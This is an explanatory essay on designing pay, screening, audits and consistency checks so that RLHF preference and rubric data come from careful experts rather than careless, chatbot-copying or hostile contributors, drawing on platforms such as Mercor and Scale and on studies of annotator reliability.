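# Designing incentives that draw expert human feedback and screen out careless or harmful contributions to AI alignment data

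## How human feedback trains a model and why contributors' incentives matter

Companies that build language models shape the models' behavior partly by collecting people's judgments of their answers. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards answers that people preferred. The platform is whoever collects the feedback and sets the rules and payments. A contributor is anyone who supplies feedback, paid or unpaid (research papers also use "annotator" and "labeler"). Some contributors know the subject and take care, some don't, and a few want to make the model worse. The platform mostly sees only what they submit, so it has to use pay, tests, penalties and the weighting of feedback to attract good contributions and limit the influence of bad ones.

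### From a comparison to a trained model

The basic unit of feedback is the preference label, a contributor's judgment of which of two answers to a prompt is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that platforms ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Contributors often also mark how strongly they prefer the winner, though training commonly keeps only which answer won. A label can be good even when both answers are wrong, because the winner only has to be better than the other answer.

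RLHF then assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 for A raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. Rawat notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) that economists have long used the same formula, called the binary logit model, to study consumer choice.

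A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer developers have altered so that it returns a single number, the score of an answer. Developers fit it by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all labels, of

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Under this loss, a mistaken label does the most harm when the right answer was clear. Suppose the reward model already scores A two points above B. A label favouring A has a loss of 0.13 and barely moves the scores, while a label favouring B has a loss of 2.13 and pushes them about seven times as hard. The loss also averages over labels rather than people, so someone who labels ten times as many pairs has ten times the influence, and the fastest labellers are unlikely to be the most careful readers.

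In the last step of RLHF the reward model stands in for the contributors. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with strength λ, keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on answers unlike those it was fitted to. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, the ideal trained model gives it a probability π(y) in proportion to

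π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model by solving this expression for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the difference between their rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the labels. DPO is simpler to run, but it does not address poor labels. Like RLHF, it also merges everyone's choices into one implicit score, and Rawat points out that it does so without any theory of whose preferences should count.

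### What experts supply besides comparisons

Comparisons are now the cheaper kind of human feedback. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but systematically biased. People are still needed for tasks at the limit of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney to do this kind of work.

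Much of that work consists of writing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a worker at the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours. The feature explains that a model can practise programming against an automatic test because code either runs or it doesn't. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so the laboratories are paying professionals to create one.

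Practitioners call such a list of criteria a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. An AI judge generally does the scoring. Lambert reproduces a rubric for judging answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while its softer principles cover clarity and engaging language.

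Rubrics work as a training signal, though the gains so far are modest. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, curated by experts. The mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this probably overstates the gain, because the same validation prompts were used to choose the best version of the model. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about content and fact stayed unmet. Experts also provide the standard for checking the AI judge. For *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), annotators validated the judge against 100 examples they had graded by hand, each with an overall label and four sub-scores.

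Carelessness does more harm in writing rubrics than in labeling preferences. A bad criterion in a rubric affects the score of every answer the model tries on that prompt, whereas a bad preference label is one among many thousands.

### Five kinds of contributor

Rawat observes that labelers "may be inattentive, strategic, ideologically motivated", or simply the product of how the platform hires. For the purpose of designing incentives, five types are enough:

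- The expert knows the subject and reads the answers. Experts gain pay, and sometimes the satisfaction of a better model. They cost the platform a high fee, because they have other things to do.
- The careless contributor gains time. This need not involve bad intentions: Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, mention exhaustion and lack of expertise, and Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, makes a comparison with doctors, whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire. The platform pays full price for something close to coin flips.
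- The chatbot-copying contributor pastes in a machine's answer and pockets the gap between the human price and the machine price. The platform gets the systematic skew that it was paying people in order to avoid, in fluent and consistent prose that looks like good work.
- The agenda-driven contributor gains influence over the finished model, for instance over its politics or the products it recommends. Such a person may be knowledgeable and very careful. The cost is a model that leans towards the views of whoever tried hardest.
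- The hostile contributor gains from the damage itself. The platform may end up with a model that misbehaves, and withholding a few dollars is unlikely to put off someone who didn't come for the money.

Careless and harmful contributors damage the data in different ways, although these are roles more than fixed types of people, and an expert may become careless later the same day. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of all labels come from coin flips, A's share falls to 58%, and enough labels will still show that A is ahead. If that fifth comes instead from people who always vote for B, A's share falls to 48% and the reward model learns to prefer B. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people reduces the noise from coin flips but doesn't correct the bias from people who always vote for B.

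### The economic vocabulary

Moral hazard arises because the platform cannot see a contributor's effort, so contributors may gain by slacking. Someone paid a dollar per label earns the same for three seconds of clicking as for five minutes of reading. Adverse selection occurs earlier, at hiring, when an offer may attract mostly people who lack the knowledge the platform wants. An advertisement for "medical experts" at $25 an hour will appeal more to people with no medical job than to surgeons.

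A rule is incentive compatible if careful, truthful feedback is the contributor's best choice under it. Suppose reading properly takes effort the contributor values at 50 cents and raises the chance of a $2 bonus from 50% to 90%. Reading then adds 80 cents to the expected bonus, so it is worth doing. The participation constraint requires that the whole offer also beat the person's alternatives. An attorney who bills $300 an hour won't label for $100 an hour, however well the bonus is designed. The two requirements can conflict, because heavy fines for failed checks make care worthwhile but also penalize careful people, whom any check will sometimes fail, and those with the best alternatives leave first.

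A proper scoring rule pays people for reporting probabilities in such a way that they expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose a contributor thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. One such rule pays a dollar minus the squared error, where the error is the gap between the report and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). Reporting 70% then earns 79 cents on average, and reporting 100% earns 70. A simpler scheme, which looks fair but isn't proper, pays a dollar times the probability the contributor gave to the actual outcome. Under this scheme, the honest report earns 58 cents on average and the exaggerated one earns 70, so it rewards people for overstating their confidence.

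### Why preference labels are harder to check than image labels

If a contributor labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, anyone can catch the error by looking at the photograph again. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why preference labels can't be checked this way. First, there is typically no true label, since two people can legitimately prefer different answers. Second, the labels matter only through the model that developers eventually train on them. That model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure, spread over dozens of metrics, and it depends on many people's work, so no one can tell from it how one contributor affected the model.

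Legitimate disagreement makes careless contributors harder to detect. When careful readers split 70 to 30 on a pair of responses, two of them agree only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for two people flipping coins. A platform that tried to identify people who answer at random by their disagreements would need a great many such pairs, and would suspect many honest people in the meantime.

Liu and colleagues cite studies that find noise above 20% in many preference datasets. But how much of the disagreement between contributors is noise depends on what the platform wanted them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), distinguishes three purposes. Under extension, contributors apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. Under evidence, contributors tell the designers something they don't already know, which may be a fact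 (whether a dose of medicine is right) or a community's standards (whether people there would find something offensive). Under authority, contributors represent the public and have a right to decide. Coyne suggests authority for politically controversial matters, such as whether a model should take a stance at all.

Dissent means something different in each case. Coyne's example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For that purpose, dissent from the researchers is error. Anthropic's early work of the same year, which Coyne interprets as an example of evidence, let contributors decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. Disagreement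 among contributors who report on facts still suggests that someone is mistaken. But when contributors report community standards or exercise authority, Coyne advises against testing them by their agreement with the designers' labels or with one another, because the platform set out to collect the spread of opinion.

A bonus for matching the designers' answers is reasonable when the purpose is extension, but if contributors were recruited to represent the public, it rewards them for giving the designers' views instead. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement in published datasets, since a contributor told only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whose standard to apply. This is plausible, though Coyne offers no experiment to support it. Random clicking is still useless as evidence or as a vote, so under those two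 purposes a platform needs some way to catch people who aren't reading without also punishing people who read and disagree.

### What a platform can score a report against

With no true label to hand, a platform has four things that it can compare a report with.

A project can check contributors' work by planting items whose answers it has already settled. This suits facts and extension. However, someone has to settle those answers first, and contributors who learn to recognise the planted items can answer only those carefully.

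A quality check can ask a contributor the same question again later and compare the two answers. People who honestly disagree with the majority pass this test because their answers only have to match their own earlier ones. Contributors with a consistent agenda also pass, and anyone who consults the same chatbot both times might too.

Rawat points to older work in economics showing that payments based on how people's reports relate to one another can draw out truthful opinions even when no one can verify them at the time. But people can agree for bad reasons, such as when they share a misconception, arrange their answers privately or use the same chatbot.

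It can also wait for a later outcome, such as whether code that a contributor approved later failed or whether a forecast came true. An outcome doesn't depend on the designers' opinions or the crowd's, so it is the hardest of the four to dispute, but many questions of tone or taste never produce one. Lambert stresses that preference labels work best on answers from the current family of models, and by the time the outcome is known, the developers may have moved on to another model. Contributors will also want to be paid long before then.

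## Paid expert platforms and how they screen people

A platform that has no true answer to check a report against can still choose who does the reporting. AI laboratories often leave that choice to intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI (which owns the work platform Outlier). These firms find lawyers, doctors, programmers and people from many other trades, assign them to a laboratory's project and pay them. According to Mercor's *AI & Data Usage*, the company earns a margin on the client's rate, and only once it has placed someone. This gives it a reason to fill places quickly, though the risk of losing a client who finds the data useless presumably restrains it.

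### What the work pays

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, so the high hourly rates reported in the press must be rare, or paid for only a short part of the day. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, and Surge advertises litigators who have appeared before the US Supreme Court. Both are sales claims reported in 凤凰网's translation of The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, and Scale's figure probably counts everyone registered with the company.

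Pay varies widely. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives the top rate in its title, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports $150 or more for highly credentialed professionals. Besides the $400 for civil rights attorneys, PYMNTS lists $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 to people with some postgraduate study, or a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two or three years' experience.

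Ordinary data work pays far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the US union CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers and found median pay of $15 an hour. These workers are a different group from Mercor's attorneys, but the two markets overlap, so someone who earns $15 an hour rating search results has a strong reason to apply for an "expert" job that pays $50.

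### Getting in

Mercor's generalist applicants submit a résumé, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and complete a brief paid assessment. Mercor describes its AI interview as an on-camera test of subject knowledge and communication, with AI-generated questions. Contractors must also pass an identity check and a background check before starting work. They get one attempt at the identity check, for which they need the physical document in hand, and the background check usually takes one to two weeks. Some people also do a paid work trial, without direct feedback. Applicants with a good enough record can later skip some of these steps, because Mercor lets hiring managers make "instant offers" based on earlier interviews and assessments.

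ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. To get professional tasks for testing language models, ByteDance recruited more than 1,000 people with at least three years' practical experience. Together they held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Candidates first sat an exam in their own field, then did a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. At least one senior annotator reviewed each trial task and accepted it, sent it back or rejected it.

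ByteDance then had at least one other expert in the field review every set of grading criteria line by line, and had senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. No one could submit more than three prompts, so a bad contributor who passed every check could have written at most about 0.2% of the 1,346 tasks in the final set. That cap seems underrated as a safeguard because it works even if no one identifies the bad contributor, though it also means recruiting and testing hundreds of people for a few prompts each.

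Platforms can't tell from a licence or a trial task whether someone will still read each answer after dozens in one evening. A licence shows only that they knew the subject when they earned it, and people take care over trial tasks.

### A screening game

A simple example, with purely illustrative numbers, shows what an entry test can and can't do. A job pays $100 an hour for 10 hours, and applicants first take an unpaid one-hour test. Experts value their time at $80 an hour and pass with probability 0.9. Non-experts value theirs at $15 and pass with probability 0.3. Over ten hours, the job is worth $200 to an expert beyond the value of their time, and $850 to a non-expert. Before the test, then, their expected gains are

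expert: 0.9 × $200 − $80 = $100

non-expert: 0.3 × $850 − $15 = $240

Experts and non-experts both apply. The test rejects 70% of the non-experts who take it, but it doesn't discourage them from applying, and they have more to gain from trying than the experts do. The quality of the final workforce therefore depends on who applies. If ten experts and 90 non-experts apply, nine experts and 27 non-experts pass, and three quarters of the people hired don't know the subject.

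Making the test longer would make this worse. An expert gives up $80 for each unpaid hour and stops applying once the test takes more than two and a quarter hours, whereas a non-expert would accept a test of nearly 17 hours. Cutting the pay also causes adverse selection. At $85 an hour, an expert expects to lose $35 by applying, while a non-expert still expects to gain $195.

So Mercor has a good reason to pay for its assessments. If the platform in the example paid $100 for the test hour, an expert's expected gain would double to $200. But a non-expert's would also rise, to $340, and the platform would pay to test many unqualified applicants. An unpaid three-minute interview before the test reduces that expense and costs an expert only about $4 of time.

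Mercor lets some people retake its interview and asks them not to share the questions, according to its *AI Interview Guide*. Retakes help an expert who had a bad day, but they help guessers more. If each attempt in the example were independent, a second try would raise the expert's chance of passing from 90% to 99% and the non-expert's from 30% to 51%. Leaked questions would presumably narrow the gap further.

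### Catching people after they start

Scale's work for Google is the best-known case of screening that reportedly failed. Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to use authorities in various fields to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc. magazine's report on the programme, which drew on internal documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what the documents call "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former workers told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that many spammers got paid anyway. Some spammers Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

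Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. That could be true even if a great deal of spam came in, and outsiders still can't tell how much got through. The story's details come from one magazine's reading of the documents and from former workers.

According to Inc., Scale's memos also called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This is a poor rule because it excludes the real experts in those countries, and anyone with a VPN can get around it.

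Now suppose that the platform in the example audits each new hire's first hour and dismisses, without pay, anyone who looks like a non-expert. Let d be the share of non-experts it catches and f the share of experts it wrongly flags. The expected gains become

non-expert: 0.3 × [850(1 − d) − 15d] − 15

expert: 0.9 × [200(1 − f) − 80f] − 80

Non-experts stay away only if the audit catches more than about 92% of them. If caught, they lose an hour, which they value at $15, and if not, they earn $850. Experts stop applying if the audit wrongly flags more than about 40% of them. An audit that catches 70% of non-experts and wrongly flags 10% of experts is still well worth having. Of the nine experts and 27 non-experts who passed the test, about eight of each would remain. But half the workforce still wouldn't know the subject, and anyone who could return under a new name would try again.

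Mercor makes returning harder by allowing only one attempt at its identity check and by banning anonymising services in its *Account Security and Conduct*. Contractors on hourly projects log their time in Insightful, a program that takes screenshots, and Mercor won't pay for hours worked outside it. Each week Mercor reviews the logs and removes time that looks idle, unrelated to the task, or assisted by AI where the project forbids that. Its *LLM Usage Policy* bans asking a chatbot to judge answers or write justifications. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor defends the software as necessary for recording hours accurately and preventing cheating.

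Screenshots catch idleness much better than shallow work, and they can also mislead the platform about honest people. 凤凰网 describes a television writer, Chris, who was afraid that Mercor would remove him for being slow. He turned Insightful off while he read instructions, and when he ran over the time limit he stopped the clock and finished the work unpaid. If many people do this, managers will see tasks apparently completed on schedule, conclude that the limits are generous, and may shorten them. The same feature describes a retail expert whose time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She then turned off the timer too, and asked chatbots for help.

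### Deposits and withheld pay

A deposit attacks the weakness of the audit directly, by making it expensive to get caught. Say that people who pass the test must put down a sum D before they start, and lose it if the audit flags them. A non-expert's expected gain is then

0.3 × [850(1 − d) − (15 + D)d] − 15

With 70% detection, this falls to zero when D is about $278. At that deposit, and with a 10% false-flag rate, an expert still expects to gain about $50 and so applies. But the margin for error is smaller than before, because experts now leave once the audit wrongly flags more than about 20% of them.

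Many of the people who would have to pay such deposits don't have the money. At the median wage in the CWA survey, $278 is more than 18 hours' pay, and 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Economists use the term limited liability for the problem that a penalty can't take more from people than they have at stake. Contributors would also have to trust the platform. Katya, the unemployed writer whom the Verge article follows, closed Mercor's page the first time she saw it because it looked like a scam, and a request for $278 probably wouldn't have reassured her. Worst of all, a platform that keeps forfeited deposits makes money whenever a contributor is wrongly flagged, and the contributor usually can't see the evidence. A neutral party could hold the deposits, but someone would still have to decide the disputes.

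Platforms withhold pay instead, which amounts to a deposit that contributors build up by working. Mercor can reduce or reverse payment for the affected work, remove a contractor from projects and, in the most serious cases, suspend access to the platform. Contributors need no cash up front, but withholding pay can also drive away experts. If the audit came after all ten hours and anyone it flagged lost all their pay, the detection rate needed to deter non-experts would fall from 92% to 80%. But a wrongly flagged expert would lose ten hours worth $800, so experts would leave once the false-flag rate passed 11%. The expected gains below assume 70% detection and 10% false flags wherever there is an audit.

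| Rule | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid test only | $100 | $240 |
| Test, then audit after one unpaid hour | $75 | $58 |
| The same audit with a $278 deposit | $50 | $0 |
| Test, then audit after ten hours with all pay withheld | $10 | $30 |

The late audit is worse than the deposit because it nearly drives out the experts and still leaves non-experts with something to gain. A platform that relies on withheld pay should check early, before an honest person has much to lose.

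Mercor says it withholds pay for hours only in cases of fraud, policy violations, spam, or time logged without working, and that a human reviewer always makes the decision. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's warning in project rules that some hours "may be automatically deducted or removed before payout", unless the automatic deduction is provisional. Contractors can dispute a removal either way.

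The prospect of future work can also serve as a deposit. Someone who stands to lose $278 worth of later projects has the same reason to behave as someone who has put down $278 in cash, but only if they believe there will be more work for them. Mercor tells contractors that the end of a project doesn't hurt their standing unless fraud or poor performance was involved, and a good record can bring the instant offers described above.

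### Sudden endings, unpaid time and falling pay

Contractors have good reason to doubt it. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta, affecting 5,000 people, according to dev.ua's *AI startup developing products for Meta fired thousands of people*. In an email, Mercor blamed "changes in project scope", and soon afterwards it offered the same people similar work at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. One contractor says "it was all very sudden" in VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, which reports that they had expected Musen to run until December.

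Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. A later one was almost identical but harder, and paid $8 an hour less. The Verge's reporter interviewed more than 30 workers along the data supply chain, and nearly all described projects that became more demanding while time limits shortened and pay fell. People who talk to reporters may be unhappier than most, but Katya and Chris both enjoyed their early projects, and Advisor Perspectives found Mercor contractors who called the pay excellent. The complaint is therefore more about how long good terms last than about the work itself.

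Mercor's rules give contractors little recourse. The project team's decision to remove someone is final, and support staff can't overturn it, although the contractor may ask the project lead for context. Each team sets its own formula for the quality threshold, typically based on the number of tasks reviewed, the negative ratings and any disputes the contractor won. Not every task gets feedback. Some secrecy makes checks harder to game, but the threat of removal can only improve someone's work if they know what better work would look like.

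Unpaid training is harder to document on the expert platforms. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter summarising a December 2025 press investigation, reports that Outlier workers described 40 hours of unpaid onboarding and effective pay that fell from about $50 an hour to about $20. This account is second-hand and may describe the worst cases. If it is accurate, the policy deters experts more than non-experts, because 40 unpaid hours cost the expert in the example $3,200 and the non-expert $600. Mercor counts its own webinars as paid time when they are part of the engagement.

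The evidence is firmer for ordinary data work. In the CWA survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours a week effectively earns about $13.60 an hour once three unpaid hours are included. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This matters for screening as well as fairness, because in an audit, a careful person who hasn't been trained for a task will look much like a non-expert.

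Screening also creates privacy risks for the people who go through it. Mercor collects identity documents, recorded interviews and screenshots of people's computers. Bindley reports in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (2026) that workers filed at least seven class actions after a data breach at a third party, alleging that Mercor collected and exposed their personal data. The allegations haven't been tested in court, but experts with other options may decide that a side job isn't worth the risk.

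### What to ask a screened expert for

Once a platform has found real experts, it has to decide how to use their time. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for experts to judge answers, scoring each one against a rubric or comparing them in pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in matters such as precision and analytical depth. Then 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. Each lawyer used rubrics written by other legal experts on some tasks and pairwise comparison on the rest.

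Comparing answers worked better than scoring them with a rubric. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score 4.73. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers from large firms at $1,000, although many of the large-firm lawyers worked for free. At those rates, a comparison costs about $4 with a data-company lawyer or $32 with a large-firm lawyer, and a rubric score costs about $10 or $79.

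However, the better answers were also longer, which is a serious problem. The researchers collected 300 more comparisons with the length difference reversed, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that held across the whole dataset, the remaining advantage would give a success rate of about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. This adjustment may be too large, because a thorough legal answer often has to be long, and length may have helped the rubric scores as well. Still, the lawyers may have been fast partly because they picked the longer document. Rubrics also record why one answer beat another, which a bare preference doesn't. For a platform that only needs a ranking, comparisons seem to be better value, provided that it controls for length.

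The same lawyers' choices suggest how often an audit might flag experts by mistake. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in only 66.2% of cases, though they generally saw different versions of the answers, which probably lowered the figure. A platform that judged people by whether they agreed with the majority on a single comparison would flag about a third of its real experts. In the screening game, experts accept that rate if they would lose only an hour by being dismissed, but they leave if they would lose a $278 deposit.

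### Setting pay by auction

All of this takes the hourly rate as given, but the platform often doesn't know what rate an expert would accept. A second-price (Vickrey) auction is a standard way to find out. When the platform is the buyer, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Suppose three lawyers would work for no less than $90, $120 and $150 an hour. If each bids that minimum, the first gets the job at $120. Bidding $100 wouldn't have earned that lawyer more, because the second-lowest bid sets the pay, and bidding $130 would have lost the job. Bidding below one's minimum only adds the risk of winning at a rate too low to be worth it.

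Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, adapt the idea to buying the answers that go into preference data. Their sellers are four language models rather than people. Each model submits an answer and declares its quality. The platform buys the two answers with the highest declared quality and pays both sellers the second-highest figure. Having no other quality check, Zhang and Duan assume that quality is proportional to length.

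They argue that honesty is the sellers' best policy, as in an ordinary Vickrey auction, but the argument doesn't carry over to this rule. Overbidding is dangerous in an auction where the winner has to pay, but here the winner gets paid, so any seller who can exaggerate should. If two honest sellers declare 300 and 200, a third whose answer is really worth 50 can declare 1,000 and collect 300. The platform could measure the length itself, but then the seller can pad the answer.

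The experiment assumes truthful reports, so it doesn't test how sellers would bid, but it does provide useful evidence about which pairs to buy. Zhang and Duan took an existing dataset of about 64,000 instructions, each with four answers rated by GPT-4, and paired the best answer with the second best instead of with a random one of the other three. With a quarter of the data, the model trained on these pairs did better than one trained on the ordinary pairs. With all of the data, it did worse than the ordinary-pairs model when each was compared with the untrained model, though a version that gave more weight to pairs with a large quality gap roughly matched the ordinary-pairs model.

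An auction for human experts would have the same screening problem. In the example, nine experts and 27 non-experts passed the test. Since they have already taken it, the experts would ask for $80 an hour and the non-experts for $15. An auction for nine places would go to the lowest bidders, so non-experts would fill all nine at $15.

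## Checking contributors by expert review and by repeated questions

However a platform recruits contributors, it still has to find out whether they are reading the answers. It can't rely on the trained model's accuracy for this. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the winner and the loser in 10% of a reward model's training labels, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The platform therefore has to check people's work directly, either by having an expert judge some of the same pairs of answers or by showing contributors some pairs twice. Liu and colleagues worked out how much a platform learns from each kind of check.

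### Agreement with an expert

In their model, a contributor judges each pair with care with probability η (eta), the commitment rate, and otherwise flips a coin. A careful contributor prefers answer A with probability p, the share of all careful readers who prefer it. The expert prefers A with probability q. A careful contributor and the expert agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

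pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 + c)/2, where c = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A coin flip agrees with the expert half the time, whatever the expert thinks. Averaging c over all the pairs then gives

chance of agreeing with the expert = η(1 + c)/2 + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + cη)/2

The number c measures how clear the contributors' preferences are and how closely the expert shares them. It is 1 if everyone always picks the same answer, 0 if people are equally likely to pick either answer in every pair, and negative if the expert tends to prefer the answers that contributors reject.

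Suppose c is 0.2, as it would be if careful people, including the expert, split about 72 to 28 on every pair. A contributor who reads everything then agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs agrees 58% of the time. The expert would have to review about 6,500 labels from each contributor to tell them apart with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the first and a 5% chance of wrongly passing the second. At $4 a comparison, roughly what the data-company lawyers in JudgmentBench cost, the review would come to $26,000 per contributor.

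Some real tasks are clearer than this. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If they were all reading carefully, c was about 0.43, and the number of reviews falls to about 1,250, which is still more than most platforms could afford for every contributor.

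The platform also has to know c, because an agreement rate determines only the product of c and η. Wu had 50 people compare answers from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic preference dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. The dataset's researchers and annotators had agreed with each other 63% of the time. The 56.1% rate could mean that Wu's participants read everything but had different tastes from the original annotators, which would put c at 0.12. It could also mean that c was 0.26, as the 63% suggests, and that they read fewer than half of the pairs.

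### The best an expert could do

Liu and colleagues also asked how few reviews could possibly be enough, even for a reviewer who knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. They compare a contributor whose commitment rate is at or below a penalty threshold, such as 0.8, with one who meets a target, such as 1. Whatever test the reviewer applies to n labels, the chances of the two possible mistakes add up to at least

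½ · e^(−nD)

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the two contributors' labels look on average. The proof uses Le Cam's method, a standard argument that no test can reliably separate two sources of data that produce nearly the same results. When most pairs are close calls, a careful person's labels look much like coin flips, so D is tiny.

In the example with 72–28 splits, D is about 0.005, and getting the combined chance of error down to 10% takes at least 330 labels, though even the best test for someone who knew the splits would need about 1,130. The figure of 6,500 is much higher because a real expert doesn't know the splits and supplies just one more opinion, which is on the minority side 28% of the time.

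For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), the minimum was about 100 to 500 reviewed labels per contributor. It was much lower for the fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. If a contributor labels 1,000 pairs a week and the platform checks everyone weekly, reviewing a few hundred labels per contributor is impractical. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford that many reviews might as well hire the experts to do the labeling, though it would then have to check the experts' labels.

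The general conclusion is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because nobody asked a crowd about each pair to measure how preferences split. For PKU and Skywork, the researchers took preference probabilities from reward models and adjusted them to match recorded labels. They used GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback and human ratings of individual answers for HelpSteer.

### Agreement with oneself

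Liu and colleagues' alternative is to slip some pairs into the work a second time and see whether the contributor gives the same label. A coin-flipper matches half the time. A careful contributor matches with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) measures honest inconsistency: it is the chance that someone who has read a pair carefully is so undecided that the repeat label is effectively random. So

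chance of agreeing with oneself = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a contributor who reads everything matches 95% of the time, and one who skips a fifth of the pairs matches 86% of the time. The gap is now nine points instead of two. Rates near 100% also vary less from sample to sample, so a little over 100 repeated pairs would separate the two contributors as reliably as 6,500 expert reviews.

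The same comparison works for any values of c and δ. The Fisher information of a check, which is how much one checked item reveals about η, is

k² / (1 − k²η²)

where k is c for expert review and 1 − δ for repeats. The number of checks needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to it. With the values above and η at 0.9, one repeated pair is worth about 57 expert reviews. Repeats are the better check whenever 1 − δ is greater than c, that is, whenever careful people agree with themselves more than they agree with the expert. This also matters for pay, because a bonus tied to a noisy check rewards luck.

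In Liu and colleagues' comparison, repeated questions had a lower error rate than the theoretical minimum for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on PKU, where most pairs are close calls. But the researchers simulated the repeats from the formula above instead of having people relabel data, so the result depends on contributors behaving as the formula assumes.

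One of its assumptions is that anyone who read a pair carefully the first time will do so again. If people decide afresh each time whether to read, the contributor who skips a fifth of the pairs matches only 79% of the time. This lower match rate makes carelessness easier to detect, but a platform using the original formula would conclude that this person reads 64% of the pairs rather than the actual 80%.

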